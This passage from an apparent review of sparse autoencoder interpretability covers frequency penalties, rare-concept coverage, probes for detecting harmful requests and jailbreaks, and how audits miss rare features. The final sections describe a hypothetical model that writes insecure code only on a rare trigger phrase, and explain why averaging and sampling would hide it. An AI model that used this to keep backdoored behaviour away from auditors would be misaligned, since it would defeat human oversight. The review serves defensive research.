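Splitting a dense feature can also lower the penalty without changing what the dictionary represents. Suppose a feature fires on 40% of tokens, and training replaces it with several features that each fire on an equal, non-overlapping share of those tokens. With a frequency scale of 0.1, the total penalty in units of $\lambda$ is as follows.

| Number of features | Density of each | L0 penalty | Quadratic penalty |
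|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.44 |

The L0 penalty does not reward splitting the feature, but the quadratic penalty falls from 2.0 to 0.8 when four features replace one. Smith and colleagues themselves warn that the quadratic penalty may promote dividing a dense feature into several equally uninterpretable ones, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug".

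If a common feature splits into four, the list of active features on a single token gets no shorter, because one of the four fires wherever the old one did. A ranking by average effect could become more crowded. Feature D, which scores 0.004, would become four features scoring 0.001 each, all still ahead of R at 0.0002. D would have to split into more than 20 parts for them to rank below R. A density filter for features above 10% would also no longer catch any of the four parts.

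The interpretability results are some evidence against pure splitting. If a feature split into four parts, each as uninterpretable as the original, the parts would have the same combined weight and the same scores, so the frequency-weighted average would not change. An improvement suggests that the parts are easier to describe or that some uninterpretable firings have disappeared. But features that are easier to describe aren't necessarily closer to what the model uses. For example, a model might represent position in a sentence as one continuous quantity. Four features, one for each quarter of the sentence, would be easy to label but would obscure that single quantity.

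A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues argued similarly that dense features might be the basis directions of a dense subspace, and that breaking them up could move the dictionary further from the model even as interpretability scores rose. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc, unlike the standard penalty, which is related to describing the activations as briefly as possible. The researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible, and that they had shared the penalty as an idea for others to build on, without claiming it was better. One of them added that ad hoc training methods often work well in machine learning, provided that the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure that.

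Smith and colleagues had not extensively tested the new dictionaries on tasks such as steering or probing. They were also unsure whether removing dense features was the right goal, since some might be legitimate and others pathological, and a frequency penalty does not distinguish between them. To test directly for splitting, one could find all the new features that point along an old dense feature's direction and measure the share of tokens on which at least one of them fires. If that share were still about 40%, the penalty would have divided the dense feature among several new ones without reducing their combined density.

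### What Gemma Scope 2 adopted

Later in 2025, the same team used a modified version of the penalty in a large public release. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main sparsity penalty is also quadratic, but in a different quantity:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\left(\|f(x)\|_0-L_0^*\right)^2$$

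Here $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active features and $L_0^*$ is a target chosen in advance. The main penalty keeps this number near the target but does not directly limit how often any one feature fires. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a second penalty aimed at high-frequency features, whereas the earlier experiment had replaced the main penalty.

They measured firing frequencies on about 51 million tokens (50,000 sequences of 1,024). An aggressive version of the secondary penalty could eliminate every feature that fired on more than 10% of tokens. The method can therefore control density, but the paper does not test where the information from those features went. In SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, more frequent features were still slightly less interpretable.

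A 10% cutoff would hide no features in a dictionary that has none above 10%, but the model may still be computing something dense. Sun and colleagues traced density to the activations of Gemma 2, and changing the dictionary doesn't change a model's activations. If Gemma 3 has similar activations, the same information must be in less frequent features, in the constant or in the reconstruction error.

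Gemma Scope 2 also includes transcoders with a skip connection, a linear map from the input straight to the output that bypasses the features. The map can represent the linear part of a layer's computation, so the transcoder doesn't need features for that part. It is similar to the linear channel that Deng and colleagues placed beside an SAE to absorb dense activity. Skip connections gave better reconstruction at the same L0. On one acronym prompt, attribution graphs also needed fewer features to reach a given share of the total influence. McDougall and colleagues don't report whether the skip connection reduced the number of dense features. The computation it absorbs no longer takes up space in the list of features, but researchers also have no features to label or ablate for that computation.

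A few dictionaries had a short extra round of training that also penalised changes in the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. The standard training loss doesn't include a concept's effect on the output, and this penalty partly corrects that. A rare concept with a large effect gets more weight than before, but because the penalty is still averaged over tokens, that weight remains proportional to how often the concept occurs.

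Changing the training text is another option. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, where medical concepts are much more common than in general text. The table lists this alongside the other corrections, with the step at which each one acts.

| Correction | Entry point | What it removes | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density cutoff | Cut | Every feature above a chosen density | Hides useful features, such as alphabet features at 11% to 16% |
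| Ratio | Averaging | The density factor | Means little when a feature has fired only a few times |
| z-score | Averaging | Differences that chance could explain | Still favours common features, especially in very large samples |
| Inverse-frequency weight | Averaging | Part or all of the density factor | The ranking depends on the weight, and a strong weight rewards single firings |
| Effect per firing | Averaging | The density factor | Is noisy for rare features |
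| Average baseline | Baseline | A feature's usual activation | Gives dense features a score when they are inactive |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty | Dictionary training | Most or all features above about 10% | May split dense features into less frequent ones |
| Skip connection | Dictionary training | The linear part of a layer's computation | Leaves that part without features to examine |
| Narrower training text | Dictionary training | Competition from concepts outside the domain | Requires the researcher to choose the domain in advance |

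## Rare concepts and safety-relevant features

Most of these corrections help only with features already in the dictionary. So whether a search misses a rare danger depends first on which concepts the dictionary covers, then on how often the feature fires in the text the researcher searches.

### Which concepts get a feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured the coverage of their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token. The model described each feature, and a human rater judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept.

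*Scaling Monosemanticity* compared coverage with frequency for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements with many mentions almost always had a feature, and elements with few or none did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features.

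| Dictionary | Live features | A concept has a 50% chance of a feature at slightly below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million features | 1.0 million | One token in 1.0 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | One token in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | One token in 12 million |

The curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided after rescaling by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues infer that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If each feature needs a fixed number of examples, the training text also has to grow in proportion to the concept's rarity. With an illustrative 1,000 examples per feature, learning the once-in-a-billion concept would take a trillion tokens.

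This is roughly what Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts in its simplest case. But the SAEs were trained on text much like the model's own training text, so a rare concept might lack a feature either because the SAE saw too few examples or because the model itself represents the concept less distinctly. London's boroughs are some evidence for the first explanation. Claude could list all of them and name individual streets in many, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary.

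The test may also understate coverage because it included only the five most active features. A borough whose feature ranked sixth would count as missing, and common features may well have taken some of the top five places. This probably doesn't explain the link between coverage and frequency, though, because common features should be about as active on the name of a rare metal as on the name of a familiar one.

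A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A ranking would then split the city's effect between two general features, and a reader might not notice that the combination mattered.

### Recovery when the true features are known

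Artificial data can separate the effect of frequency from other causes. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, then trained four SAE designs with the same number of features and the correct L0 of 20. In one setting, every true feature fired on 0.625% of samples. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 6% down to one in 316,000, which is closer to what researchers see in real dictionaries.

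| SAE design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

TopK gives the clearest evidence that rarity matters. It recovered nearly all the features when they were equally common, but less than half when their frequencies varied, even though the average number of active features was the same in both cases. The other three designs failed even with equal frequencies, so rarity can't be their main problem. With unequal frequencies, all four designs recovered almost only the most common features.

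Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of missed rare features. If TopK recovered exactly the most common 43% of features, it would cover about 98.6% of all firings, so recovering the other 57% would barely improve the reconstruction. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in this setting, although one recovered about five times as many features as the others.

*SynthSAEBench* would allow a similar test with 16,384 known features, but its main results are averages over features, with no breakdown by frequency. It recommends training SAEs with only 4,096 features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, assumes that such SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common concepts, and treats the other 12,288 as outside the dictionary. This is plausible, but Chanin does not test it, so it is not evidence about coverage.

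*SynthSAEBench* shows that a feature can detect its concept unreliably. It measures detection with the F1 score, which is high only if a feature fires on most occurrences of its concept and rarely on anything else. The best SAEs scored about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to isolate.

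### Training on selected text

One remedy is to train the dictionary on text where the concept is common. Suppose a disease's name appears once in 5 million tokens of web text and once in 50,000 tokens of medical text. By the rule from the Claude study, a general dictionary would need about 5 million live features to have a 50% chance of covering the disease, while a medical dictionary would need about 50,000.

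In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) describe a way to find such text from a small sample. They started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers, searched a large web corpus for similar passages, and found 13.9 million tokens. They then fine-tuned a general SAE with 16,384 features on those passages. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original sample made the SAE worse on that format, probably because it was fitting the sample's layout.

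Coverage was measured by listing the ten tokens that each feature promotes most and counting how many of the corpus's tokens appeared on at least one list. The specialised SAE covered significantly more of the rare tokens than an SAE fine-tuned on general web text. This measure is indirect, because a feature can promote a word without firing when the word's concept is present.

They also tested whether specialised SAEs help remove a bias. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could use gender to guess the profession. They then ablated the SAE features most responsible for the gender signal. For this test, they used five biographies to find 8 million tokens of similar text. The table gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession.

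| Dictionary and treatment | General SAEs | Specialised SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full size, ablation only | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Full size, ablation and retraining of the classifier | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth size, ablation only | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth size, ablation and retraining | 57.1% | 88.5% |

At full size, retraining the classifier removed almost all of the specialised SAEs' advantage. With one-eighth of the features, the advantage remained large, so specialised training seems to help most when the general dictionary has too few features to cover the domain. The test provides less evidence about rare concepts, because gender and these two professions are common in ordinary text. Choosing which features to ablate also required balanced data, which a researcher looking for an unknown problem would not have.

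O'Neill and colleagues trained their medical SAEs from scratch instead of fine-tuning a general one. They used 195,000 question-and-answer examples, about 50 million tokens, mostly from medical entrance exams. At the same L0, their SAEs for two Gemma 2 models explained 15–20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs. The remaining error was also harder to predict from the activations with a linear map, which suggests that the medical SAEs missed fewer linear features.

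Some of the new features were specific, such as one for infectious mononucleosis. For comparison, O'Neill and colleagues list Gemma Scope features that include one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". But the comparison favours the medical SAEs if the test text resembles their training text. Explained variance is also an average that mostly reflects common patterns. An SAE can reduce its error on exam questions by modelling their format and standard phrases, without gaining a feature for any rare disease. Counting the diseases that have a feature and those that don't, grouped by frequency, would be more informative.

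A feature can score well for interpretability and have a convincing label even if training did little to match it to the model's own concepts. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real model while constraining the features' directions or firing patterns to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

### Giving more weight to the worst reconstructions

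Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training objective, so that rare but badly reconstructed concepts count for more. Their method, tilted empirical risk minimisation, replaces the average loss over the $N$ examples in a batch with

$$\tilde L(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on example $i$, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it gives the weight of each example in a training step:

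$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t L_j}}$$

For example, suppose a batch has nine examples with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3.

| Tilt | Value of the objective | Weight of the worst example |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.49 | 45% |
| 5 | 2.54 | 99.96% |

Tilting the loss can greatly increase a rare concept's influence on training. In batches of 4,096 tokens, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears in about 0.4% of batches. If the tilt is high and the concept has by far the highest loss in those batches, it determines about 0.4% of training steps, roughly 4,000 times its share of the tokens.

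But the weights depend on loss, not rarity. A garbled passage may have a higher loss than a rare concept, and training would then concentrate on it. A rare concept that the SAE already reconstructs fairly well from common features would get less weight than under ordinary training, and might never get its own feature.

Muhamed and colleagues tested a tilt of one billion on a very small model trained on children's stories. The resulting SAE had lower error on rare tokens than one trained the ordinary way, but slightly higher average error. It had only 64 features, with 16 active on average, so the average feature fired on 25% of tokens. In most dictionaries for large models, the average feature fires far less often, so this experiment is weak evidence about features that fire once in a million tokens.

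In the physics experiment, adding a tilt to the fine-tuning raised the share of rare tokens that the features covered, and larger tilts raised it further. The features also fired more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which the SAE detects more concepts but gives less precise control over each one. A feature in a ranking may therefore represent a rare concept along with more common ones, and its label may describe only the common ones. The method also takes more computation, and high tilts can make training unstable.

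### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues built their detector for harmful requests to test whether SAE features help with a practical safety task. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the training data. Some prompts looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

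The baseline was a linear probe trained on the full activation vector. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts. The model's activations therefore contained the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, in a form that a simple detector could read.

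SAE features did worse than the linear probe. No single feature could fit even the training set well. A probe that combined about 20 features fitted the training and validation prompts but did noticeably worse on the new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The SAEs were originally trained on web-style text that included none of the chat model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap to the linear probe.

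Some of the information was missing from the SAE's reconstruction, so even a detector that could use every feature at once would not have recovered all of it. On prompts unlike those in its training set, a linear probe trained on the reconstruction scored 0.048 lower than one trained on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after fine-tuning. On familiar prompts, the difference was below 0.003.

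### Does rarity explain the gap?

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even in a perfect dictionary. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts imperfectly or missed some of them. They may also represent misleading patterns in the training prompts as well as they represent the real signal, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the real signal.

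Rarity would most directly explain why SAEs miss some concepts. A concept such as "the assistant is about to refuse" hardly occurs in web text, so an SAE trained on web text is unlikely to learn it. Consistent with this, O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on general text lacked refusal features, while those trained on chats had them.

If rarity explained the rest of the gap, training the SAE on more harmful requests should have helped. Smith and colleagues added the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data, repeated different numbers of times. They also reset some features at random, in case the existing ones left no room for new concepts. Neither change made a significant difference. They suspect their measurements were noisy, so they could have missed a small benefit, but the result is evidence against a simple shortage of examples.

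The method of choosing features is also unlikely to be the main cause. Smith and colleagues chose features for the sparse probes with two methods, which gave similar results. One used the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts, which favours common features, as the earlier examples showed. The other used a regression that penalises the use of many features and selects them for how well they predict the label together.

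Rarity in web text probably explains part of the original gap. The rest seems more likely to arise because the concept of harmful intent is spread over many features, or because the SAE represents it imprecisely. A linear probe can add up hundreds of small contributions, but a probe limited to 20 features cannot. If the gap arises this way, no single feature should rank first for harmful intent, and correcting for frequency would not produce one.

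A linear probe therefore seems the better detector for a known danger with labelled examples. Smith and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and expect such probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. The case for ranking features is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, but that is also when rarity is hardest to overcome.

### How often an audit misses a rare feature

Suppose a researcher runs 2 million tokens of ordinary text through a model and examines every feature that fires. A feature with a density of one in a million would be expected to fire twice. If firings are independent, the chance that it never fires is

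$$(1-10^{-6})^{2{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-2} \approx 14\%$$

The table gives the chance of missing a feature completely for other densities and sample sizes.

| Density | 2 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token in a million | 14% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| One in 10 million | 82% | 37% | 0.005% |
| One in 100 million | 98% | 90% | 37% |

If a feature fires on one token in a million, a sample needs about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. In general, the number of tokens needed is about three divided by the feature's density. Understanding the feature takes more examples. One of the evaluation filters described earlier requires a feature to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and a one-in-a-million feature has about a four in a billion chance of doing so.

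The risk is higher in real text because firings come in clusters. If the feature fires ten times in every document that mentions its concept, two expected firings amount to only 0.2 expected documents, and the chance of missing the feature in 2 million tokens rises from 14% to about 82%.

The same arithmetic affects the count of live features. Templeton and colleagues counted 65% of the features in their largest dictionary as dead because they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead, and one that fires once in 100 million has a 90% chance. Some of the dead features may therefore be working detectors for very rare concepts, although many probably never fire. Deleting dead features to save memory could remove those detectors too.

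Choosing text where a rare feature fires more often reduces the number of tokens needed to find it. If a feature fires on one in a million tokens of ordinary text but one in 1,000 tokens of a set of safety test prompts, 2,000 tokens of those prompts give the same 14% chance of missing it as 2 million tokens of ordinary text. With 10,000 tokens of the prompts, the chance falls to 0.005%.

### Rare in web text, or rare in the tests too

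Many safety-relevant concepts are not especially rare, because people often write about them. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and security flaws in code. They caution against inferring much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying. A feature for lies in fiction may activate fairly often, while a feature for the model's own intention to deceive, if one exists, could activate much less often.

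Other concepts, such as requests that imitate a known jailbreak, are rare in web text but common in safety tests. An SAE trained on web text may have no feature for them, and the model's response to them may then end up in the error nodes. Error nodes hid the cause in Anthropic's graph of a refused request. But if the feature exists, it will fire often on the test prompts, so averaging over those prompts won't bury it. OpenAI's search for misaligned-persona features benefited from this because it used prompts that tend to bring out misalignment.

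A rare feature can look too common when its density is measured on the test prompts. If it fires on 20% of the tokens in those prompts, a 10% density cutoff would hide it, even if it fires on only one token in 10 million of web text. Measuring density on general text avoids this mistake.

Frequency bias is most worrying for concepts that are rare in both web text and the tests. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, and the phrase appears in one test prompt in 10,000. A set of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of not containing the phrase. If it appears once, averaging the score over all the prompts divides the feature's effect on that prompt by 2,000.

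| Step | Rare in web text, common in the tests | Rare in both |
|---|---|---|
| Training the dictionary on web text | The concept may get no feature | The concept may get no feature |
| Averaging scores over the test prompts | Little disadvantage | The average hides the effect |
| Auditing the features that fire | Finds the feature if the audit uses the test prompts | Probably misses the feature |
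| Training on selected text | Can help, because researchers know what to select | Needs a sample of something nobody has identified |
| Linear probe | Works if there are labelled examples | Has no labelled examples to learn from |

For features that are rare everywhere, Muhamed and colleagues suggest replacing the ranking with an alarm. Researchers would tag features associated with rare and worrying concepts in advance, then investigate any input that strongly activates one of them. An alarm can respond to a single firing because it doesn't average over tokens. But the dictionary must contain the feature, and someone must have recognised its importance from the few texts on which it fires. There could also be many false alarms. If 1,000 tagged features each fired on one token in a million, and rarely at the same time, there would be an alarm about once every 1,000 tokens, or roughly one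 per long answer. The threshold for a strong activation would have to exclude nearly all of these without excluding the one that mattered.
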